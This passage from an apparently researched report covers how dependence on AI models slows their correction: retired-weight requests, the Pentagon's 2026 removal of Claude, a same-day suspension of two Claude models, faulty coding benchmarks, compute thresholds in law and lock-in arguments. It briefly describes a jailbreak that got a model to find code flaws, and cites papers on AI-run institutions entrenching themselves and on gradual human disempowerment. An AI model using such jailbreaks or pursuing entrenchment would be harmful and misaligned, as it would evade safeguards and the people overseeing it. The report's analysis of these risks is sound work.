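The developer who started the thread about text-embedding-3-small asked OpenAI to release the model's weights if it shut the model down. Others asked for the weights of Sora 2, a video model due to end in September 2026, and some of GPT-4o's supporters wanted that model's weights released too. Wu counted 976 posts that called for long-term preservation or independent use, about 3.5% of the posts that made any demand. That count includes requests to keep old versions available, so fewer posts asked for the weights themselves.

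Releasing GPT-4o's weights would let the insurer keep its prompts and researchers repeat old experiments. But OpenAI could not reverse an update on downloaded copies, as it did with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, or send sensitive conversations from those copies to another model. People who wanted GPT-4o for its manner would have little reason to install a repaired version that behaved differently, and they could fine-tune their copies to flatter them more.

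The case for releasing the weights is stronger for an embedding model. It produces lists of numbers rather than advice, so a faulty copy has fewer ways to hurt anyone. A company with the weights could also keep processing questions for as long as its collection was useful. But the company would still have to live with any fault in the model, such as poor results in some languages, until it was willing to recompute the collection.

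OpenAI can also keep retired weights without releasing them, so it can restore a model later. It says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by asking its sales team for dedicated computing capacity. Their prompts would keep working, and OpenAI could still change the model or cut off access.

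## Two government-ordered withdrawals of Claude models in 2026

In 2026 the US government forced two removals of Anthropic's Claude models, on dates that neither Anthropic nor most users had chosen. OpenAI, by contrast, chose when to retire GPT-4o and could reverse its decision. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems. In June, Anthropic switched off two new models for every customer on the day it received a government order, and the government lifted the order 18 days later.

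### The Pentagon's order

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow it to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that existing rules already prohibited those uses.

When talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products for military work. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

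News reports date the designation differently because it happened in steps. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) lists a social media post on 27 February and a formal notice dated 3 March that arrived on 4 March. CBS News gives 5 March, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly confirmed the notice (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo telling commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national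 security operations and had no viable alternative. Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

Davies called the risk from Claude "unacceptable", but the military kept using it in the war with Iran, which had begun the day after Hegseth's post. Removing Claude immediately would presumably have been too disruptive. Reliance on it had therefore delayed the start of the withdrawal, and the exemption clause allowed further delay wherever Claude was hardest to replace.

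The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on 26 March and restored the situation that existed before the dispute. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers, according to the passage WFMD quotes. On 27 August she ruled against the government again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record behind the government's actions as "slim", and Lin found that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

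The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to block the other designation while the case proceeded. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war (Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it.

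Anthropic's victories in California therefore never stopped the Pentagon from removing Claude.

### How Claude had become part of military work

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Palantir, which makes defence software, worked with Anthropic to host Claude on them. A person familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift through and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection that would let it issue a weapon command.

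Much of this happened through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Maven had become hard to avoid. A Pentagon official said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven's users could depend on Claude without having chosen it.

A Reuters report carried by Military Times, based mostly on anonymous officials and contractors, describes two ways Maven depended on Anthropic. Claude ran inside the platform, and developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and *workflows* (series of automated tasks). One source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. The second kind of dependence is less urgent, because a finished program doesn't usually stop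 working when its author loses a programming tool. But the developers still need another way to maintain what they built, and prompts that suit Claude may not suit the model that replaces it.

Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon had built *agents* (programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself) to search large amounts of data. They expected to lose these agents when they changed supplier.

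### Recertification and staff resistance

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models". The magazine reported that the swap itself takes minutes, but the work before and after it is slow. A replacement model needs security reviews and approval before anyone may use it on a classified network, and someone has to disconnect and rebuild each link between Claude and other software. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon can take months. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, as in the hospital example.

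Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that *recertification*, the certification needed when a new system replaces an existing one, could take 12 to 18 months. Better engineering shortens most of the work of moving to another model, such as rewriting prompts, but it does little to shorten a review that someone else has to carry out. However, an organisation can get much of the review done in advance. If approval takes twelve months and rebuilding the software takes three, an organisation that does one after the other following a withdrawal order needs fifteen months. Having a second model already approved would reduce that to three.

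The Pentagon had only one approved model on its classified networks when the dispute began. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, nevertheless said on 17 March that he was "pretty confident" of meeting the deadline. He said the disruption would be "minimal" because workflows on the competing models were very similar. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* also reported that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models and would add Google's next.

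On the same day, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic tools it was using for the Iran war (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Both statements can be true if Michael was talking about how the models behave and Stanley was talking about the work needed to install them. In May, Michael himself said of classified systems that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily" (Political Bytes, 2026).

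A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". They sometimes did Claude's former work by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

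Stalling like this can be sensible for the team doing it. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to move off Claude now, or 130 if it waits until just before the deadline. If it thinks there is a 40% chance of a settlement that makes the move unnecessary, it can expect waiting to take 0.6 × 130 = 78 hours on average. Waiting takes less time on average than moving now whenever the team thinks the chance of a settlement is above about 23%. An order that may be reversed is therefore harder to enforce than one that everybody believes is final, and the two lawsuits probably kept people hoping for a reversal.

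Several smaller companies moved much faster. Within days of the announcement, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). They depended on large military contracts, so they had a lot to lose by waiting, and they may also have had less to rebuild.

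### What the Pentagon had achieved by the autumn

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline in Davies's memo, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, and said all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

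The BBC's sources described a later and less orderly withdrawal, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. Several said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering the week before the October statement, and that Claude was supporting operations against Iran. They also said Claude was part of Maven, where it helped to identify potential targets. One said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

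This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. Palantir may have switched the main system while some teams kept older workflows. TVN24's summary gives no date for what the sources said about Maven, so they may have been describing it as it was earlier in the year. Davies may also have granted exemptions. The BBC said it was not known why the Pentagon had missed its deadline.

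Michael was more guarded in a television interview on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic had refused (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His answer did not rule out other uses. In May he had described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter that the whole government was dealing with. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon had removed Claude from most or all of its operational work by early October.

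If so, the removal took a little over seven months from Hegseth's post, about a month longer than the Pentagon had allowed but well under Saunders's estimate. His figure may not have applied to much of the work, because Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Pentagon's leaders could also prioritize approvals, which an ordinary contractor could not do. Political Bytes reported that eight companies had signed deployment deals by early May, so the Pentagon had plenty of potential suppliers.

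An organisation can stop using a model before it has replaced everything the model did. The staff who went back to Excel had complied with the order, but they were working more slowly. In September one US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. That comparison exaggerates the loss from removing Claude, because the official blamed missing features on the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, such as agents and access to email. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the portal only on 31 August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

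Opinions about the replacements also conflict. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The two men were on different sides and were describing different versions, and neither offered test results.

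Michael did agree with his critics that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government directive under export-control rules to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disabled the models for everybody that day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored access.

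Most public information about the reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak.

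The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

Anthropic could block connections from abroad, but location would not distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from her American colleagues. A company may also have one account for its whole staff, or put the model inside a product used by people whom Anthropic has never dealt with. If 5% of workers are foreign nationals, the chance that a company with 40 employees has at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Blocking only the affected people would have required their employers to identify them, and Anthropic had no time to arrange this.

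*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. With such checks, most customers could keep their access under a similar order. But everyone would then have to prove their nationality to use a model, and governments might find it easier to issue such orders if fewer people noticed them.

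All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers had moved to Fable 5 only within the previous three days, so most could probably return to an older Claude model with prompts and tests that still worked. Similarly, when OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users went back to a version they already knew. Customers who had adopted Fable 5 for something that older models could not do had no fallback.

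There is little evidence of serious disruption. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the interruption but gave no examples of how their work was affected. Its own employees lost access too. The two models had been available only briefly, which limited how much anyone could have built on them, and the same order a year later might have caused far more disruption.

### Whether wide use is a reason not to recall a model

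Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

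Two arguments are mixed together here. The first is that the fault was trivial. If other public models could find the same flaws, disabling Fable 5 protected hardly anyone. This argument doesn't depend on how many people used the model. But it relies on Anthropic's description of evidence that the government had not published in its letter, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome.

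The other argument is that many people would lose the model. Wide use makes a withdrawal more disruptive, but it also lets more people exploit a real fault, so the harm from the fault may grow as fast as the disruption. Wide use is therefore a good reason to demand convincing evidence before a recall, but not to leave a serious fault alone. The figure of hundreds of millions is presumably the number of people who had access to the model, and far fewer can have come to rely on it after three days.

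Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is more persuasive. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and says that narrow jailbreaks affect every safeguard in use. If that is right, a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would justify withdrawing every model, and regulators would need a way to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

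### How the two cases compare

The Pentagon needed months and Anthropic's customers had hours, yet the customers may well have had the easier switch:

| | Claude in the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | More than a year on classified networks | Three days |
| Integration | Maven, agents, automated workflows, trained staff | Little time to build anything |
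| Notice | 180 days, with possible exemptions | None |
| Substitutes | Rival models, which first needed approval | Older Claude models that customers already knew, and rival models |
| Who had to act | The military and its contractors | Anthropic |
| Outcome | Operational use apparently ended after about seven months | Access ended the same day and returned after the controls were lifted |

Advance notice of a withdrawal helps dependents most when they have a lot to rebuild. It would have helped few customers of a three-day-old model, but a same-day shutdown of Claude in the Pentagon would have interrupted work on a war. A supplier or government deciding how much notice to give would therefore learn more from how long dependents have been building on a model than from how many there are.

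Who had to carry out each order also mattered. Anthropic could carry out the June order by changing access to a service it controlled. In the Pentagon, thousands of separate decisions by staff and contractors could speed up or slow down the removal, and not all of those people agreed with the order.

Almost everything differed between the two cases, so they cannot establish which of these differences mattered most. Both orders also came from the same government, in the same year, against the same supplier. The Pentagon is a poor guide to ordinary dependents because it can order its own staff to switch, attract several of the largest AI companies as replacements and speed up its own approvals, and a hospital has none of these powers. Neither case involved a fault in the model that both sides acknowledged, so the cases are weak evidence of how willingly dependents would give up a model they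 themselves believed was dangerous. Nobody has published a figure for what either withdrawal cost the models' users.

The legal position may affect others who depend on Claude for longer than the technical work does. On 13 November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that government contractors using Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and possible disruption, despite the ruling in California. Amodei had said the designation allowed contractors to keep using Claude for other customers, but a contractor that did so would have to keep that work separate from its Pentagon contracts.

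### Running models locally after a withdrawal

Customers who have lost a hosted model without warning, or seen it happen to someone else, may decide to run an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic had also just given some customers another reason to consider this by keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. A company that runs its own model doesn't have to give the developer any data. Anthropic acknowledged that its policy did real harm to its relations with customers.

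It is unclear how many customers have moved because of these two cases, but those that would lose the most in a sudden shutdown probably have the most reason to. Suppose a local model costs a company 10 a year more than a hosted one, including any loss from using a weaker model, and the hosted model has a 20% chance each year of disappearing suddenly. If the company could switch at a cost of 5, staying with the hosted model loses it an average of 1 a year, so it stays. A company that would lose 80 in a sudden shutdown loses an average of 16 a year by staying, so it moves.

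The companies that move are thus the ones that would find it hardest to change models again. Before the move, the supplier could correct the model, even if the company suffered for it. Afterwards the company still relies heavily on a model, and the developer can no longer correct the company's copy. The same combination made the stroke table so hard to correct. If the model turns out to have a dangerous fault, the company can keep using it for as long as it likes, and other people may suffer most of the harm, which the company leaves out of its own calculation.

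A government that withdraws hosted models too readily could therefore make later withdrawals less effective. On 12 June, one letter to one company was enough to stop all use of two models. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, copies would have remained in use, as copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

However, running a model locally doesn't protect law-abiding customers against a ban on its use. Claude was already running inside the Pentagon's own secure networks, but the order, which applied to users as well as the supplier, still ended its use there. A defence contractor that had downloaded a banned company's weights would also have to stop using them for Pentagon work. Local copies do protect against a supplier withdrawing a model, whether by choice or because a government makes it do so. A ban on a downloaded model is also hard to enforce, so people willing to break the law may keep using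 it.

Military customers may push suppliers in the same direction. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation and accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own model could be a risk. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority wrote of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, but the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. A supplier that wants military contracts now has some reason to give up its ability to change or stop a model after delivery. It would then need the customer's cooperation to repair a fault.

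Customers can protect themselves in ways that leave models correctable. The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Claude by using several suppliers, any of which can still update or withdraw its own model. To do the same, the insurer with dozens of repairs in its prompt would have to keep maintaining and testing a second version of that prompt for another supplier's model. It could then keep working if it lost either model, and would have less to fear from the suppliers' ability to correct them. Such an exit plan would have been enough for most customers in June, when the order affected only two models from one company.

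It is a weaker answer for customers outside the United States. The June directive applied to them by definition, and a European hospital that uses two American suppliers could lose both if the US government issued the same order to each. As a reasonable precaution, the hospital could keep a small open-weight model for emergencies and use a hosted one day to day. No one could recall the local copy, but the hospital would not have built its procedures around it, so it could replace the copy fairly easily if someone found a fault.

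## Benchmarks and compute thresholds that others build into decisions

Both government orders against Claude named particular products or their maker. Laws and company policies more often set a threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing used in training, and apply to any model that reaches it. Developers report benchmark scores, buyers use them to compare products, and legislators copy thresholds into statutes. Fixing a faulty benchmark then makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, and changing a faulty statutory threshold changes who has legal duties.

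### SWE-bench Verified and the people who relied on it

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before programmers dealt with the request. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. Many of the tests turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each. In August 2024 it released 500 of these problems as *SWE-bench Verified*, a corrected version of the original benchmark.

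OpenAI relied on the new version to assess risk as well as for publicity. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide what precautions a model needs. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, so a fault in the benchmark could distort a safety decision.

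Other developers began to report their scores whenever they launched a model, so the benchmark had the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting it.

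They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test checks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

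That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had been confident that only 5% to 10% were faulty. It pointed out that each project's maintainers had accepted the original fix and that three engineers had checked each problem. But maintainers who accept a fix have only established that it works, and have no reason to check whether a different correct fix would also pass the tests.

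The second fault was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or some problem descriptions word for word. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

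Later scores are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July, failing about 20 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions, or it may have seen the answers, and the score alone does not show which.

Better tests would fix the first fault but not the second, because the answers are in public code that nobody can withdraw and have already affected the weights of trained models, as the images from LAION-5B did. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same. It advised them to use *SWE-bench Pro*, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, until better tests were available.

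### The recommendation OpenAI took back

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, four and a half months after making it. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it checked the benchmark's tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

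Most of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests let incomplete solutions pass. A model can therefore pass some of the broken tasks, which is how it can score 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they may have missed faults in the other 445. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. It released GPT-5.6 Sol that same week, and the model scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That interest is not evidence that the audit was wrong, especially as OpenAI had found similar faults in a benchmark it had helped to create. An outside group could check the audit by reviewing a random sample of the tasks.

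Removing broken tasks can change which model comes first. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 are broken:

| | Sound tasks passed (of 70) | Broken tasks passed (of 30) | Original score | Score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 5 | 60% | 79% |
| Model B | 50 | 12 | 62% | 71% |

If a benchmark's maintainers remove tasks, anyone who kept each model's result on each task can recalculate the scores in minutes. If they rewrite the tests instead, someone has to regrade the old solutions or, if nobody saved them, rerun the old models. Rerunning may be impossible for a hosted model that its supplier has shut down, such as GPT-4o.

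### Who kept reporting the scores

Anthropic kept using both benchmarks after OpenAI had rejected them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports scores of 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro. It describes the Verified problems as confirmed solvable by human engineers, although OpenAI had reported five months earlier that many were not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, leaves out Verified but reports 81.2% on Pro.

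OpenAI and Anthropic stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores at different times, so buyers had fewer scores to compare in the interim. In June, R&D World (2026) published a table with Verified scores for four Claude models but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table had SWE-bench Pro scores for all five models, but OpenAI retracted its support for that benchmark the following month.

Sites that rank models reacted in different ways. Epoch AI has labelled its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed" but kept it online. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page on a Princeton leaderboard, engineers have checked every task and found it "non-problematic". The benchmark's own website, SWE-bench, recommends it for "reliable evaluation".

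The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, includes SWE-bench Pro in its public dashboard of AI progress. According to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS fixed faults in the software that runs the test, published a version of the dataset for that software, and checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. CAIS would have to repeat much of this work to switch to a different benchmark, though the effort would be modest compared with the Pentagon's.

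By September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, was ranking coding agents on three other benchmarks, including DeepSWE, whose tasks were written from scratch so that no model could have seen the answers. Anthropic examined Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE and found that hidden tests written around a single solution had rejected some equally valid ones. Anthropic has an interest in explaining away its model's failures, but engineers had found the same fault in both versions of SWE-bench. Users who switch benchmarks to avoid contamination may therefore still face unfair tests.

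### Training compute as a legal line

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, a good estimate is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

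Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any *systemic risks* (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) and report serious incidents. The Commission also has powers over such models once they are on the market.

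Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above that threshold but well below the American one of 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, also use 10²⁶. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

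Companies have built procedures around these laws. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework that sets out how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

Lawmakers had practical reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the model. Training above the threshold is expensive, so most small companies and universities fall below it. Contamination and badly written tests do not affect a count of operations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

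Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Developers keep finding ways to produce the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every eight months, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁴ a little over two years later. Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a large model's output, or by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

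Cheaper hardware also allows more companies to train models above the threshold, including some far less capable than the best. A fixed threshold can therefore be too high to cover an efficient small model and too low to exclude an unremarkable large one. Raising it would exclude more models of both kinds, and lowering it would cover more of both.

### How each law allows the number to change

| Text | Threshold | Who can change it | What has happened |
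|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | No change by August 2025, when the duties began to apply |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | The commerce secretary, or the president | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| California | 10²⁶ | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
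| New York | 10²⁶ | The legislature | Other parts of the definition changed before the law took effect |

The EU has a fairly quick procedure for changing its threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It does this by *delegated act*, which changes limited parts of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then each have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

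The Commission can also correct the result for a single model without changing the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Designation suits an efficient small model much better than a lower threshold would, because it does not impose duties on every other model of that size. But the Commission has to gather evidence about each model. The criteria for designation include benchmark results, so a faulty benchmark could affect the decision.

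Biden's order was the easiest of the four to change. It gave 10²⁶ as a temporary figure and required the commerce secretary to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept 10²⁶, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting requirement along with the threshold, and Trump did not replace the number.

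California and New York nevertheless adopted the same number later that year. Revoking the order had as little effect on these copies as taking down DukeMTMC had on its derivatives, so each state now has to correct its own copy.

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour keeping some kind of compute threshold, even if the number changes. The legislature can ignore the advice, and any change requires an ordinary bill.

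New York's legislature has already revised its definition once. The version it passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with a revenue test of $500 million, like California's, and kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so hardly anyone had organised their work around the old definition. A similar change in 2030 might meet more resistance from companies that had arranged their training or finances to stay below a threshold.

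Users of a benchmark can each decide to stop using it. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified on the day it published its audit, and Anthropic had left it out of a major launch by September, but others still recommend it, so the correction has reached only some users. A developer that considers the legal threshold of 10²⁵ obsolete still has to notify the Commission. But if the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the presumption would end on the same day for every model between the two thresholds, without anyone having to persuade each developer separately.

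## Whether such dependence could last for decades

Almost all the artefacts in these cases are ten years old or younger, so nobody has been able to observe whether reliance can delay a correction for decades. People who believe it can must argue from theory, from older technologies or from the dependence forming now.

Writers on the long-term future also use the word "lock-in" in a stricter sense. *What is lock in*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time. Reliance lock-in has no minimum duration. A hospital that cannot afford to replace a faulty model this year is locked in, even if it replaces the model next year. Showing that reliance lock-in also meets Finnveden's definition takes further argument.

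### Three arguments for lasting effects

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, could keep an institution stable for far longer than any in history. Past institutions changed because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, rebellion, and new technologies that favoured new values. AGI might remove these causes. Computers can preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals indefinitely by correcting copying errors. AI systems that do not age could carry out those goals, and other systems could use the record to check that they did. If the institution were also strong enough to stop rebels and rivals, it might last for millions of years.

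In this argument, the institution lasts because its founders set out to preserve it and gave it the power to defend itself. The argument does not assume that anyone relies on the institution. Nobody is trying to preserve the faults in the stroke table, so anyone extending the argument to a released artefact would have to explain how dependents' reluctance to switch could protect it as well as deliberate defence protects an institution.

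In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly against the view that the effects of today's choices fade over time. He argues that AI-run institutions, people who live indefinitely and control over the values of future beings could all preserve early choices, and that a concentration of power could leave nobody able to overturn them. Applying his argument to downstream reliance is also an extension, but it fits more easily because an accident of timing could matter. A faulty standard that would normally last ten years might last much longer if AI-run institutions adopted it in the ninth year.

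*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that reliance on AI could cause people to lose influence irreversibly, even if no AI system seizes power. The paper starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, institutions have less reason to serve anyone. Competition pushes each company and country to adopt AI, and people who lose influence over the economy find it harder to defend their influence over the state.

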